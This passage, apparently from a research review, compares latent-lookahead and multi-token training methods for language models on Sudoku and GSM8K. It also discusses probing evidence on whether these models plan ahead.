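Pause tokens aren't a fair control for computation, because the model processes them all at once, while each latent vector depends on the one before. A better control is a version that runs the same number of passes but trains only the last latent vector to predict a token. On both sizes of Sudoku, it beat next-token training but fell short of the full method, so the extra computation and the later targets each account for part of the gain. Parallel heads, which add later targets without adding computation while the model writes, also helped, but their benefit levelled off as the number of tokens grew, while the benefit of latent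 lookahead kept increasing.

Noci and colleagues also trained deeper next-token models on 4×4 Sudoku. A 32-layer model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 89% for the two-layer model after 15 latent passes, with about the same computation. This is weaker evidence because the deep model had about 15 times as many parameters to fit with just 1,800 training puzzles.

The advantage mostly disappeared in pretrained models. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Its GSM8K score was 38.0% without latent lookahead, 39.0% with four latent vectors and 37.9% with six. Qwen2.5-0.5B did not improve on Sudoku and gained at most 0.7 points on GSM8K. Noci and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would leave less to gain, but the new procedure may instead be hard to learn after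 pretraining.

*Can the Future Inform the Present?* (2026) tries to get a similar benefit with almost no extra computation. The model uses its multi-token predictions to refine its prediction of the next token within a single pass. The paper calls its early results "inconclusive" and suggests the method may work better in larger models.

### Evidence from inside the models

None of the four main papers compares the ordinary hidden states of models trained with different objectives, as Zhong and colleagues did for paths through graphs. Zuhri and colleagues and Gerontopoulos and colleagues report only how well their models perform. Mahajan and colleagues found that attention in the backward model stays mostly within the relevant group of tokens, and they leave probes and activation patching to future work. Their finding helps explain why the backward model's summaries are useful, but it doesn't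 show what the forward model learned from them.

Noci and colleagues did examine the model's internals, specifically the added latent vectors. They converted each vector into probabilities for the four Sudoku digits. As the model added more vectors, the prediction from the first one moved towards the correct digit. Some vectors still spread probability across several digits. These vectors are lookahead representations, as expected, since the loss trains them to predict later cells.

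The comparison of attention patterns comes closer to showing planning. The model did worse when each latent vector could attend only to earlier ones than when attention ran in both directions. We would expect this if predictions for later cells improve the choice for the first. But blocking that attention also prevents the first choice from benefiting from the later passes in any other way, so the advantage of attending in both directions could come from extra computation rather than planning.

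Researchers could tell them apart in the Sudoku example by changing the latent vector for the later cell so that it represents 1 instead of 3, then checking whether the model changes the first cell from 1 to 3. If it did, the model would be planning in the full sense.
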